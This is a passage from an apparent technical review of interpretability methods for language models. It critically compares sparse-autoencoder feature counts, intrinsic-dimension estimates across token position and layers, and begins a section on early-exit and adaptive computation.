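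*Interpretability as Compression* gives a simpler upper bound, $L_0(B+\log_2 D)$, which comes to 1,760 bits for the 80 features. This is about 395 bits too high because it includes the bits needed to specify the order of the features, which doesn't affect the sum.

These bit counts treat all features as equally common, which they are not. Ayonrinde found that a feature's frequency falls with its rank roughly as an English word's does, in proportion to $1/(\text{rank}+6.8)$ for GPT-2 Small. An efficient code gives common features shorter names. If the 16,384 features followed this law exactly, naming the most common one would take about 6 bits and naming the 10,000th about 16. Two tokens with 40 active features each could then differ by hundreds of bits if one activated common features and the other rare ones.

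### Dictionary size and feature splitting

Larger dictionaries need fewer active features for the same accuracy. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the error of their GPT-4 autoencoders from the dictionary size and the number of active features, $k$. According to the formula, the error is about 0.30 with 32 active features from a dictionary of 16.8 million, and about 0.34 with 128 from a dictionary of 131,072, where 1 is the error of guessing the mean. Gao and colleagues also point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one feature, because it would have an entry for every possible vector.

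When only one feature is active, the information lies in which feature it is. *Interpretability as Compression* considers a dictionary with an entry for every possible GPT-2 text of 128 tokens. One feature is then always enough, but specifying which one takes about 2,000 bits, more than the 1,405 bits for a real GPT-2 autoencoder with 65 active features.

A mild version of this happens in real dictionaries. As a dictionary grows, training tends to replace a general feature with several specific ones, an effect called feature splitting. *Interpretability as Compression* mentions autoencoders with dozens of features for the letter "P" in different contexts. The paper also works out the simplest case, in which an autoencoder has features for properties A and B and could add a third for "A and B together". Adding the joint feature always lowers the average number of active features, because one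 feature replaces two whenever both properties hold.

When the average number of active features falls, the average number of bits needed to specify them need not fall too. Suppose features A and B are each active on one activation in ten, independently, and a joint feature replaces them whenever both would be active. The average count drops from 0.20 to 0.19, but the number of bits rises from 0.94 to 0.95 if each feature is encoded separately. If A and B always occur together, the joint feature halves both numbers. A lower count may therefore reflect a shorter description or only a finer dictionary.

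A related effect, called absorption, can hide a property entirely. When one property implies another, as "red" implies "colour", training can use fewer active features by learning "red" and "colour, except red". A token about something red then has one active feature although both properties hold. Researchers test for absorption with the first letters of words, because they know which property should be present. Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *SoftSAE* on BatchTopK autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B. The absorbed fraction was 0.32 when the target average was 20 active features per token and 0.12 when it was 80. A lower target therefore causes the feature count to miss more of the properties an activation represents.

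Other designs increase the count. The autoencoder in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* carries features over from earlier tokens, so more features are non-zero at each token than the roughly 20 in a comparable BatchTopK autoencoder. When the researchers kept only the same number of the strongest features in each, the reconstructions were equally good, so the extra features had not improved accuracy.

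### Long vectors

With a global threshold, the number of active features depends on the vector's length. Suppose the biases are zero and the vector at "keys" in the small batch becomes twice as long without changing direction. All its scores double, so 0.8 becomes 1.6 and the number of features above the threshold of 1.5 goes from one to two. If the vector at "cabinet" shrinks to half its length, its highest score falls to 1.2 and no feature is above the threshold. TopK would keep the same two features at each token as before. The change in length would have little effect on the next layer of the language model, which rescales its input to a standard length before using it.

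Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, relate an activation's length to its number of active features more formally. If all feature directions had length 1 and were at right angles to each other, the squared length of an activation would equal the sum of its squared feature weights, by Pythagoras's theorem. If every active feature also had a weight of 1, that sum would be the number of active features.

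Real directions overlap, so Lee and colleagues derive an error bound:

$$\frac{\|x\|^2}{1+\varepsilon(D-1)} \;\le\; \|f\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{\|x\|^2}{1-\varepsilon(D-1)},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest overlap between any two directions in the dictionary (0 for a right angle, 1 for identical directions). The upper limit exists only when $\varepsilon(D-1)$ is below 1. Their GPT-2 dictionary has 12,288 features, so no two may overlap by more than 0.00008. But the overlap that their own formula guarantees for that many directions in 768 dimensions is about 0.5, and they found that trained dictionaries often exceed the guarantee. In the worst case the bound therefore says nothing about how large the weights are. The estimate can still be good if errors from different pairs of features cancel, but that is something to measure rather than a consequence of the theorem.

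Lee and colleagues used the idea to build a rule called top-AFA, which turns on features from the strongest down until their combined weight roughly matches the length of the activation, so nobody has to choose $k$. Top-AFA gave lower errors than TopK and BatchTopK at layers 6 and 8 of GPT-2 but not at layer 7. The gain also depended on an extra training term with one particular coefficient. Other coefficients gave worse results than standard TopK methods.

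An activation vector can be long because many features are active or because one is very strong. The second is probably true of the beginning-of-sequence token, since the first token in a text tends to have an exceptionally long activation but needs few features. If activations aren't rescaled to the same length, variation in the feature count can reflect both the number of active features and their strength, and the autoencoder can't separate the two. Ayonrinde rescaled every activation to length 1 before training and still found that the count varied from token to token.

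### The activation lottery

BatchTopK and Mutual Choice compare scores across features as well as across tokens. This makes sense if a feature with a higher score is always more important, which Ayonrinde calls the monotonic importance heuristic. One argument for the heuristic is that when all directions have length 1, a feature with a small weight can change the reconstruction only a little. But Ayonrinde concedes that a weak feature may still matter a great deal in some contexts, for example to what the model predicts. Features may also have different natural scales. The score of 0.8 for feature 3 at "keys" might be high for that feature, but BatchTopK drops it because other features have higher scores. JumpReLU avoids this problem by giving each feature its own threshold.

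*Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) calls the result an activation lottery, in which features that are rarely active but very strong when they are displace weaker features that are active often. A token's count may then be high because it happens to contain several strong features, or low because its features are weak.

Their remedy, Sampled-SAE, adds a step before BatchTopK. It scores each feature over the whole batch and keeps the $k \times \ell$ highest-scoring features as candidates. BatchTopK then selects only from these candidates. With $\ell = 1$, the entire batch shares $k$ features. With a large enough $\ell$, every feature is a candidate and the method is the same as ordinary BatchTopK.

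Oozeer and colleagues tested this on the sixth layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model. Scoring features by their summed squares over the batch, or by the square root of that sum, produced two to three times as many features that were active on more than a tenth of tokens. Pools with $\ell$ between 3 and 5 also made it easier to detect known concepts from a handful of features. BatchTopK had the lowest reconstruction error, and no value of $\ell$ was best on every measure.

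These results don't establish that the lottery was the problem. Oozeer and colleagues expected the square-root score to favour steady features, for example one with strength 10 on half of the tokens over one with strength 100 on a twentieth. But the score ranks the second feature higher, because its mean square is 500 and the first's is 50. The improvement may therefore have come from the smaller pool rather than from excluding rare, strong features.

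Artificial data could show whether the lottery distorts counts, because the true features are known. Oozeer and colleagues built such a test with 1,024 features in 256 dimensions, varying in frequency and strength. BatchTopK explained about 99 per cent of the variance, and Sampled-SAE did much worse. Oozeer and colleagues were still looking for the fault in Sampled-SAE's training when they published, so they had not yet compared the features the two methods recovered.

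### Learning the budget from the input

An autoencoder can predict how many features to keep for each activation and apply TopK with that number, rather than letting a threshold determine the count. In *AdaptiveK*, Yao, Zhang and Du (2025) base the prediction on how complex the text is. They had GPT-4.1-mini rate passages of 1,024 tokens from 0 to 10, on criteria such as rare vocabulary, sentence structure, density of concepts and required background knowledge. They then trained a linear probe to predict the overall rating from the activation at the passage's last token. On Pythia-70M, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.72 with the ratings.

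A sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, converts the predicted complexity $c$ into a number of features:

$$k = k_{\min} + \frac{k_{\max}-k_{\min}}{1+\exp\left(-s\left(\frac{c-c_{\min}}{c_{\max}-c_{\min}}-\frac12\right)\right)}.$$

In the default setting, $k_{\min}$ is 20, $k_{\max}$ is 320 and the steepness $s$ is 6. A predicted complexity of 3.18 gives 95 features, and one of 9.19 gives 298. In an illustration with Pythia-160M, the budget ranged from 103 features for the simplest texts to 394 for the most complex, so the maximum there must have been higher than 320.

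The range reflects an assumption about how much more information complex texts need, not a measurement, because the formula gives them a larger budget of features whether they need it or not. One passage in the paper had a budget of 298 features, but only 242 were active because the encoder gave no others a positive score.

Yao and colleagues provide a better test by varying the steepness on Gemma 2 2B. Budgets ran from 143 to 225 features at $s=2$ and from 58 to 315 at $s=12$. If complex texts needed far more features than simple ones, the wider range should have given clearly better reconstructions. Variance explained rose only from 0.738 to 0.742, even though the average budget also grew from 188 to 232. In a separate experiment that raised $k_{\max}$, doubling the average budget added nearly 0.05. At that rate, the 44 extra features alone should have added about 0.015. The actual gain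 was about 0.01 smaller, but a difference of that size between single training runs is weak evidence in either direction.

AdaptiveK reconstructed activations better than seven other designs at equal counts of active features, across several language models. But all the autoencoders learned from only 250,000 activations, one per passage, whereas a standard benchmark uses 500 million tokens. Performance after so little training depends heavily on how fast a design learns. A control that assigned the same mix of budgets to passages at random would show whether matching budgets to complexity caused the improvement.

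The labels also apply to whole passages rather than single tokens, so if a passage from a physics paper ends in a comma, the activation at the comma gets the paper's rating. Yao and colleagues checked other positions on Gemma 2 9B and found budgets of 267 features at the tenth token, 285 at the 500th and 290 at the 1,000th. Reconstruction was good at all of them, which they take as evidence that the method also works token by token. But the budget grew by only 9 per cent while the preceding text became a hundred times longer, so it mainly reflects the kind of text and is a poor measure of what has accumulated in the vector.

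SoftSAE, the design of Stępień and colleagues, uses no complexity ratings. A small network with one hidden layer reads the activation and predicts a budget

$$\hat k = k_{\max}\,\sigma(\mathrm{MLP}(x)),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes the network's output into the range from 0 to 1. Ordinary TopK gives gradient descent no way to improve this network, because a feature is either in or out. During most of training, SoftSAE therefore gives every feature a share between 0 and 1, and the shares add up to $\hat k$, which need not be a whole number. Training can then register whether a slightly larger budget would have reduced the error. A penalty of

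$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\left(1+e^{\beta(\mathbb{E}[\hat k]-k)}\right)$$

keeps the average near the target $k$. The constant $\beta$ sets how sharply the penalty rises as the average passes the target. In the last phase, Stępień and colleagues freeze the small network and switch to ordinary TopK, since the autoencoder can otherwise hide information in features with tiny shares.

The SoftSAE paper calls the variation that BatchTopK produces "largely incidental", arguing that several high scores at one token may reflect redundancy or noise rather than several distinct concepts. In SoftSAE, a separate part of the network sets the number of features for each activation, and it allows more only when they reduce the error enough to justify their use. These numbers are better evidence than AdaptiveK's because SoftSAE, unlike AdaptiveK, was given no information about which inputs were complex.

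The clearest examples come from an image model. Pictures of a single object, often a bird, on a plain background got the smallest budgets, and pictures with writing or several objects got the largest. When Stępień and colleagues removed content from complex pictures, blurring it or filling it in with background lowered the budget more than covering it with black rectangles did, apparently because the network treats hard edges as content. For language, they report larger budgets for sentences that take more context and knowledge to understand, but they give examples rather than a measured correlation. SoftSAE also can't show very large differences, because the most features a token can have, $k_{\max}$, is twice the target, or 160 for a target of 80.

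### What a flexible count gains

If tokens differ greatly in how many features they need, an autoencoder that can give some tokens more features than others should beat one that can't. Bussmann and colleagues compared BatchTopK, which can do this, with TopK, which uses a fixed number for every token. With an average of 32 features per token, BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error on both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, and replacing the activations with its reconstructions degraded the models' predictions less. It also beat TopK at averages of 16 and 64. On Gemma, BatchTopK reconstructed the activations better than JumpReLU, but JumpReLU degraded predictions less except at the lowest count. JumpReLU also varies the count, so this comparison doesn't show whether varying it helps.

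Stępień and colleagues later repeated the comparison on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, with a dictionary of the same size but different training text. The figures are variance explained, with the actual average count in brackets:

| Target average | TopK | BatchTopK | SoftSAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.828 (20) | 0.831 (19.5) | 0.821 (18.0) |
| 40 | 0.857 (40) | 0.857 (38.3) | 0.846 (36.7) |
| 80 | 0.882 (80) | 0.882 (75.6) | 0.874 (74.4) |
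| 160 | 0.904 (160) | 0.904 (150.6) | 0.891 (152.7) |
| 320 | 0.927 (320) | 0.928 (302.3) | 0.920 (302.4) |

At a target of 80 features per token, BatchTopK matched TopK's score with about 5 per cent fewer features. Going from 40 to 80 features raises TopK's score by 0.025, so using 5 per cent fewer would lower it by about 0.002. SoftSAE also used fewer features than its target, but that explains only about 0.003 of its 0.008 shortfall. On this measure, learning how many features to use for each token did worse than using the same number for every token.

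On a test of whether removing one concept's features leaves other concepts intact, SoftSAE scored 0.250 at a target of 320, against 0.174 for TopK, but it scored lower than TopK at a target of 80. SoftSAE is hard to train, so its weaker reconstructions may be due to the training procedure rather than a lack of real differences between tokens.

BatchTopK's small gain makes it unlikely that tokens at this layer of Gemma differ extremely in how many features they need, unless BatchTopK distributes its features badly, which the lottery argument leaves open. Suppose half of the tokens needed only 5 features each and the other half could use many more than 80. Moving 75 features from each easy token to a hard one would give the hard tokens 155 without harming the easy ones. Since only the hard tokens benefit from extra features, giving them nearly twice as many should raise the average about as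 much as giving every token nearly twice as many, by 0.02 or slightly more. BatchTopK gained roughly a tenth of that. Moderate differences are compatible with the table, because moving features between tokens gains little when the last few features help about as much at one token as at another.

Variance explained is an average in which long vectors count for more, so it may also hide a benefit at a minority of tokens. A direct comparison would fix the error and count the features that each activation needs to reach it. An older technique called matching pursuit makes this possible. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) builds it into an autoencoder that adds features one at a time. At each step, the procedure finds the direction $d$ that best fits the residual $r$, the part of the activation still unexplained, and subtracts that direction's contribution. If $d$ has length 1, the squared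 length of what remains is

$$\|r_{\mathrm{new}}\|^2 = \|r\|^2 - (d\cdot r)^2,$$

so the error never rises. According to *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), users can change the number of steps after training without having to retrain the autoencoder. They could therefore stop at each token once the residual's squared length is down to, say, a tenth of the activation's. Take two activations with a squared length of 100. If one loses 81 at the first step and 9 at the second, it needs two features. If the other loses 9 at every step, it needs ten. Both descriptions then have the same relative error and the length of the vector no longer affects the count, although another dictionary could still give different numbers, and choosing the best feature at each step does not guarantee the shortest list.

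## Intrinsic dimension and position in the text

The intrinsic dimension of a set of activations is the number of independent directions in which they vary locally, which is usually far below the vector's width. A rolled-up sheet of paper, for example, still has an intrinsic dimension of two, because two numbers describe any short step along it. Estimating intrinsic dimension requires no learned dictionary, which avoids many of the problems with counting features. But a single activation is a point, which has dimension zero, so researchers have to choose which activations to pool, and two reasonable choices have given opposite results.

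### Estimating dimension from two neighbours

*Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced the TwoNN estimator. For each point, it uses only the ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the distances to the nearest and second-nearest neighbours.

The ratio depends on dimension because of how volume grows with radius. Draw a ball around a point that just reaches its second neighbour. If the points nearby are evenly spread, the first neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in that ball. A ball of half the radius takes up half of a line segment, a quarter of a disc and less than a thousandth of a ten-dimensional ball. In ten dimensions the first neighbour is therefore almost never less than half as far away as the second, and most ratios are close to 1. In general, the probability that the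 ratio exceeds $x$ is $x^{-d}$, so

$$d = -\frac{\log(1-F(\mu))}{\log \mu},$$

where $F(\mu)$ is the share of points whose ratio is at most $\mu$. How densely the points lie doesn't matter, as long as the density is roughly constant out to the second neighbour.

To apply the formula, Facco and colleagues sort the ratios, so that the $i$-th smallest of $N$ has $F = i/N$. They then plot $-\log(1-F)$ against $\log\mu$ and fit a straight line through the origin, whose slope is the estimate. Five points with the ratios 1.12, 1.29, 1.58, 2.24 and 4.00 would give:

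| Ratio $\mu$ | $F$ | $-\log(1-F)$ | $\log \mu$ | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.12 | 0.2 | 0.223 | 0.113 | 1.97 |
| 1.29 | 0.4 | 0.511 | 0.255 | 2.01 |
| 1.58 | 0.6 | 0.916 | 0.457 | 2.00 |
| 2.24 | 0.8 | 1.609 | 0.806 | 2.00 |

These points lie on something two-dimensional. The fifth has $F = 1$, which makes the logarithm infinite, so we leave it out. With real data, Facco and colleagues discard the largest tenth of the ratios, since a few extreme ones can change the line's slope. For 2,500 points from a heavy-tailed distribution in 20 dimensions, the estimate was 6.05 with all the points and 22.16 without that tenth. For a rolled-up sheet, it was 2.01 either way.

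The estimated dimension also depends on scale. Facco and colleagues took points from a plane and added slight noise in 20 other directions. Samples of about 1,000 points gave a dimension of 2. The estimate rose in larger samples because neighbouring points were closer together, so noise made up much of the distance between them. A later estimator, GRIDE, uses more distant neighbours so that researchers can look for a range of scales over which the estimate is stable.

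Hadfield (2026), in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks*, notes that intrinsic dimension has no unique definition, and found that TwoNN underestimated the dimension of artificial data whose dimension was known. Facco and colleagues had found overestimates for some shapes. Absolute values from different methods are therefore hard to compare, and trends within one method are more informative.

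### The rise with position

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2026) report the best-known result on position in *Priors in Time*. They ran passages from the Pile, a large public text collection, through Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. At each position, they pooled the activations from all the passages and estimated the dimension of that set. The dimension rose steadily with position in both models. The tick marks on their plots go from 300 to 500 for Llama and from 90 to 120 for Gemma, over positions from 20 to 500. If the curves stay within those marks, the dimension rose by at most two thirds in Llama and one third in Gemma while the text became 25 times longer.

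For comparison, they shuffled the order of the activations within each passage and measured the dimension again. The dimension of this "stationary surrogate" was almost the same at every position. This rules out an artefact that depends on the position label alone, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because shuffling gives every position the same mixture of early and late activations, so any estimator should give the same dimension at each position.

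The estimator is not TwoNN. Lubana and colleagues tried better-known methods first and found them too slow, or found that they levelled off. Their own formula takes the activations at position $t$ from $M$ texts, scales each to length 1, and averages the squared cosine similarity over all pairs:

$$\hat d_t = \left[\frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\left(x_t^{(i)}\cdot x_t^{(j)}\right)^2\right]^{-1}.$$

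Suppose each activation points along one of $k$ mutually perpendicular directions, all equally common. Two activations then share a direction with probability $1/k$. Their squared cosine is 1 if they do and 0 otherwise, so its average is $1/k$ and the estimate is $k$.

This quantity is an effective rank, which counts the directions in which the whole set varies. Intrinsic dimension usually means the number of directions in which the set varies near a single point. A long curve that winds through 300 dimensions has an intrinsic dimension of 1 but can have an effective rank of 300. This difference probably explains much of the gap between the hundreds of dimensions in *Priors in Time* and the roughly ten that nearest-neighbour methods give for similar models.

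The local dimension may also grow less with position than the effective rank does. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) applied GRIDE to the last activation of 20-token sequences, and got very similar results when they repeated the experiment on two models with 128-token sequences. This only suggests a difference, because they were checking the general pattern across layers and used different models from Lubana and colleagues, although one was a close relative of the Llama model.

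The formula also doesn't subtract the mean activation, which can lower the estimate. Suppose the activations vary evenly over 500 directions but also share a common component. The estimate is about 232 if that component makes up 5 per cent of their squared length, and about 360 if it makes up 3 per cent. A common component that shrinks as the text goes on could therefore produce a rise as large as the one in Llama without any new directions. Subtracting the mean at each position before computing the cosines would settle this.

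The rise does agree with a result from a different method. Entropy estimates from the binary autoencoders of Cho and colleagues also went up with position before levelling off. Activations from different texts very likely become more varied as the texts get longer, since 20 tokens leave less room for texts to differ than 500 do.

### How much of an activation the context explains

Lubana and colleagues also measured how much an activation has in common with those before it in the same text. They found the weighted sum of the earlier activations that was closest to the current one, and computed how much of the variance across texts this sum recovers. With 500 tokens of context, it recovered up to 80 per cent. The curves they fitted to the two models' results give about 35 per cent at position 20, 55 to 59 per cent at position 100, and 71 to 76 per cent at position 500.

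Lubana and colleagues describe this share as predictable from context, but the procedure fits the weights to the same activation they are supposed to predict. With 500 vectors to combine, some of the fit would occur even if the vectors were unrelated to the activation. In Llama's 4,096 dimensions, 500 random directions would recover about 12 per cent of a vector that is equally likely to point anywhere. The plots include a random-direction baseline, but real activations concentrate in certain directions, so 500 activations from unrelated texts should also do better than random ones. The difference between the fit from a text's own context and the fit from an unrelated text would better measure how much the context contributes.

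The result still affects how to interpret the rise in dimension. If late activations largely repeat what is already present at earlier positions, a late vector can represent more about the text than an early one while adding little new information.

### From a set of activations to a single token

Lubana and colleagues conclude from the rising dimension that activations "possess more information over time" and that the number of concepts needed to explain them varies with context. The first claim is reasonable as a statement about averages. The second doesn't follow, because the effective rank depends on the features in use across texts and is weak evidence of how many are active in one vector.

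Suppose every activation consists of a single feature, drawn from a pool of 100 at position 20 and a pool of 400 at position 500. The features are equally common and at right angles to each other. The estimated dimension rises from 100 to 400, although each activation still has one active feature. If the pool instead stays at 100 and every activation has ten features of equal positive weight, the estimated dimension falls from 100 to 55. Each vector contains more features, but the vectors also overlap more.

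In the first case, a large rise in dimension may add only a few bits. Naming one feature out of 100 takes 6.6 bits and naming one out of 400 takes 8.6, so a fourfold rise in dimension adds 2 bits. A rise from 300 to 500 would add 0.7. At the other extreme, if each activation varied independently along every direction, the description length at a fixed relative error would grow in proportion to the dimension, so a rise from 300 to 500 would increase it by two thirds. Measuring the dimension can't distinguish these cases.

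An intrinsic dimension estimate also cannot rank two tokens at the same position because, like an entropy estimate, it describes the whole set of activations. A comma in a recipe and the last step of a proof would get the same number. Some estimators assign a dimension to an individual activation using only its nearest neighbours, and researchers have tried using these local values as an alarm signal. But local values also depend on the set, because they describe how the neighbours are arranged.

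### The same distribution of counts at every position

*Priors in Time* uses the rise in dimension to criticise sparse autoencoders. The argument starts from the training objective, which adds up a reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty for each token separately. In Bayesian statistics, minimising such a sum amounts to finding the most probable features given the activations, and the penalty plays the role of a prior: a belief about the features held before seeing the data. Because the penalty is a sum over tokens, the prior is a product,

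$$P(z_1,\dots,z_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(z_t),$$

where $z_t$ is the list of feature weights at token $t$. The features at one token are then independent of those at every other, and all positions follow the same distribution. It follows that the active-feature count also has the same distribution at every position.

Lubana and colleagues also state that sparse autoencoders assume a roughly constant number of concepts over time, which is a stronger claim than they proved. The distribution can be identical at every position even if one token has one active feature and the next has 80, as in BatchTopK. Only TopK requires the same count at every token. For BatchTopK, their derivation fixes only the mean count.

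A prior also doesn't determine how an autoencoder encodes a particular activation. In a JumpReLU autoencoder, an extra feature adds the same penalty to the loss at position 500 as at position 20, so the autoencoder can use more features at position 500 if they reduce the error enough. If late activations needed many more features, a plot of the average feature count against position should show it, without any change to the autoencoder. Such a plot would test the claim far more directly than the dimension of a set does.

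The 2025 preprint of the paper also contains an argument about local geometry. Suppose that near some activation the data vary in $m$ independent directions, and the autoencoder may use only $K$ features, with $K$ smaller than $m$. A fixed choice of $K$ features can cover only $K$ directions, so an accurate autoencoder has to switch features between activations that are very close together. The features would then change abruptly where the model's state changes smoothly, which would be a defect. This reasoning is correct, but it depends on the local dimension $m$, and the values between 90 and 500 are effective ranks. Cheng and colleagues found local dimensions of around ten, so a budget of 64 features is not too small in this sense.

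### The Temporal SAE

The independence assumption still has a cost, since neighbouring activations obviously do have a lot in common. Lubana and colleagues therefore designed an autoencoder, the Temporal SAE, that splits each activation into a part predictable from the context and a novel part:

$$x_t \approx D\,(z_{p,t} + z_{n,t}).$$

Both parts share the dictionary $D$. An attention layer computes the predictable weights $z_{p,t}$ by mixing information from earlier activations, and the current activation determines which of them it draws on. The autoencoder subtracts the predictable part from the current activation and passes the remainder through an ordinary TopK or BatchTopK encoder, which produces the novel weights $z_{n,t}$. The limit on active features applies only to the novel part.

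They trained this design and three standard ones on a billion activations from the middle of Gemma 2 2B. Variance explained was:

| Text | ReLU | TopK | BatchTopK | Temporal SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple stories | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Web text | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Code | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The Temporal SAE thus reconstructs activations about as well as BatchTopK. This is a modest result, because its predictable part adds weights that don't count against the feature limit. If standard autoencoders were losing a lot of accuracy because late activations needed more features than the limit allowed, removing it should have helped more.

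The predictable and novel parts behave differently. Lubana and colleagues separated the activations of a story into a slowly changing and a quickly changing component, and compared each with the autoencoders' features on a scale where 1 means the same tokens resemble each other in both. The predictable features scored 0.75 with the slow component and 0.18 with the fast one, while the novel features scored 0.19 and 0.75. TopK and BatchTopK features both scored 0.35 with the slow component and 0.54 with the fast one, so standard features mostly follow quick changes. In stories, the predictable features stayed similar within an event and changed at its boundary, while standard features tended to group tokens by word, such as every "and".

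Sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is the verb, gave a similar contrast. The predictable features grouped the words by the correct reading, and the standard ones by the misleading first impression. In another test, the text was a random walk over a 3-by-3 grid of unrelated words, so the model could learn which words were neighbours only from the text. The predictable features reproduced the layout of the grid. Replacing one word's predictable features with another's changed the model's predictions in the expected way for four of the nine words. This last test is the most informative because it shows that the model uses some of what the predictable features contain, at least for those four words.

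The size of the predictable part depends on the measure. It accounts for 74 to 81 per cent of the length of the reconstruction, a figure Lubana and colleagues compare to the 80 per cent of variance that context explains. But on its own it explains only 11 to 17 per cent of the variance, against 64 to 66 per cent for the novel part. Unlike variance, length includes the average activation, which is the same for every token. Most of what distinguishes one token's activation from another's is therefore in the novel part.

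Counting this autoencoder's active features would be misleading, because many active features can represent only a few independent facts about the context. The predictable part has thousands of non-zero weights, but they vary together so closely that their effective rank is only 20 to 30. The novel part has far fewer non-zero weights at each token but an effective rank of about 400.

### Surprisal and dimension across texts

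Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, instead grouped token activations by text, so each text has its own intrinsic dimension at each layer. They used GRIDE to estimate this dimension for 2,244 passages from the Pile, cut to 1,024 tokens, in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

Texts with higher average surprisal had higher dimension. The correlation was positive in all four models, from the early layers on, and held with two other estimators. In OPT-6.7B, an older Meta model, the rank correlation at one layer was about 0.7. Shuffling a text's tokens also raised the dimension, as did replacing a tenth of its words with random ones.

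Viswanathan and colleagues explain the link by way of the output. The unembedding, a linear map, nearly preserves the dimension of the final activations. To connect the dimension of the scores with entropy, they give an illustration in which the predictions in a text are spread evenly over all possible distributions on $D$ tokens. The average entropy is then

$$\sum_{k=1}^{D}\frac{1}{k} - 1$$

in natural-log units, which grows roughly as the logarithm of $D$. Doubling $D$ adds about 1 bit. Average entropy and average surprisal are nearly equal over a long text, which completes the chain.

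The chain does not always hold. A model that gives all its probability to a different token at every position has zero entropy, but its scores can vary in many directions. In real text, the correlation between the dimension of the scores and the entropy was 0.6 for Llama 3 8B, so much of the variation has other sources. The type of text could also explain part of the correlation. A log file that repeats the same line is easy to predict, and its activations keep returning to the same few places. Comparing texts of the same type would show how much of the correlation remains.

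This finding is about whole texts, and the estimator needs about 500 tokens to be reliable. It doesn't show that a surprising token has a richer activation than an unsurprising one in the same text. A text could have a high intrinsic dimension because each activation is complicated, or because simple activations differ a lot from one another.

Shuffling has the opposite effect when activations are pooled across texts. Cheng and colleagues compared activations at the last token of thousands of 20-token sequences and found that shuffling lowered the dimension in the middle layers. The two results can both be true. Within one text, the sentences share a subject, and shuffling breaks up the local context that makes nearby activations similar. Across texts, each coherent passage leads the model to a different interpretation, and shuffling leaves it less to interpret. Viswanathan and colleagues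 propose instead that shuffled sequences have less meaning in common and that this lowers the dimension across texts. But they also attribute the generally higher dimension across texts, around 40 compared with 10 within a text, to a lack of common meaning, so they use the same cause to explain both lower and higher values.

The link with surprisal also weakens in this setting. Viswanathan and colleagues cite earlier comparisons across datasets in which the rank correlation for OPT-6.7B was 0.51 with one estimator and 0.13 with TwoNN. Another comparison, across several models, gave −0.46. Neither the 0.13 nor the −0.46 was statistically significant.

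### The peak in the middle layers

Dimension also changes as a token passes through the layers. Cheng and colleagues measured it in five models with 32 layers, using sequences from books, Wikipedia and the Pile. The dimension was on the order of ten throughout, in vectors of width 4,096. In every model except OPT, it began to peak around layer 6 or 7, and the peak was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT, the peak lasted from about layer 17 to 23. A second, usually smaller peak followed near the end.

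The first peak seems to reflect something the models learn, since it grew during the training of Pythia and almost disappeared when the input was shuffled. Probes for grammatical or semantic properties did poorly in layers before the peak and fairly well from about the peak onward. Cheng and colleagues infer that the model first forms an abstract representation of the whole input around the peak. Viswanathan and colleagues also found a peak in the early to middle layers within single texts, so the peak doesn't depend on how one pools the activations.

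Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, measured intrinsic dimension at the last token of multiple-choice questions in 28 models. The dimensions were mostly between 5 and 37, in vectors of 768 to 4,096 coordinates. Across layers, dimension clearly rose and then fell in the outputs of the feed-forward networks, but changed more smoothly in the residual stream. On several tasks, accuracy at predicting the answer directly from a layer's activations jumped shortly after the peak in dimension. Joshi and colleagues treat this as a correlation rather than a causal link.

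They also found that adding worked examples to the prompt lowered the dimension at the final layer, much as Cho and colleagues found for entropy. Part of the fall in dimension towards the last layer probably comes from the task, because when the only sensible outputs are "A" and "B", the final activations need to differ mainly in which of the two they make more likely, however different the questions were.

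The text can still be recoverable from late layers when their dimension is lower, because by the injectivity theorem two different prompts almost surely have different activations even at the last layer. Even if a layer shrinks a direction until it barely affects the distances between neighbours, like the faint noise around Facco and colleagues' plane, a precise enough readout could still use that direction. But Lubana and colleagues' results with the Temporal SAE suggest that late layers emphasize context less. At layer 26 of Llama, the predictable part no longer made up most of the reconstruction, and they suspect that the model discards context there that would interfere with choosing the next token. Results for the same token can therefore differ considerably between layers, and a comparison between tokens at one layer may not hold at another.

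## Early exit: how many layers a prediction needs

Comparing activations at one fixed layer doesn't show how many layers each token needs before the model's prediction is settled. Early exit uses the differences between tokens by stopping a token's computation before the last layer once the prediction passes some test. Engineers developed it to save computation, but the exit layer also seems to measure how much processing a token takes. The exit layer varies a great deal from token to token, but it also depends on the test, which checks only the prediction of the next token.

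### Learning when to stop

The idea is older than the transformer. Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, let a recurrent network apply its update several times to one input before moving on to the next. After each update, an extra unit produces a halting probability $h_i$ between 0 and 1. The network stops at the first update $N$ where these numbers add up to nearly 1:

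$$N = \min\Big\{n : \sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i \ge 1-\epsilon\Big\},$$

with $\epsilon = 0.01$. If the numbers are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, the network stops after the third update. Its output is an average of the three outputs, with weights 0.3, 0.5 and the remaining 0.2. Without a price on computation, the network would tend to go on for as long as it could. Training therefore adds $\tau(N+R)$ to the prediction error, where $R$ is the weight left over for the last update. Graves had to choose $\tau$ by hand, and the results depended heavily on it.

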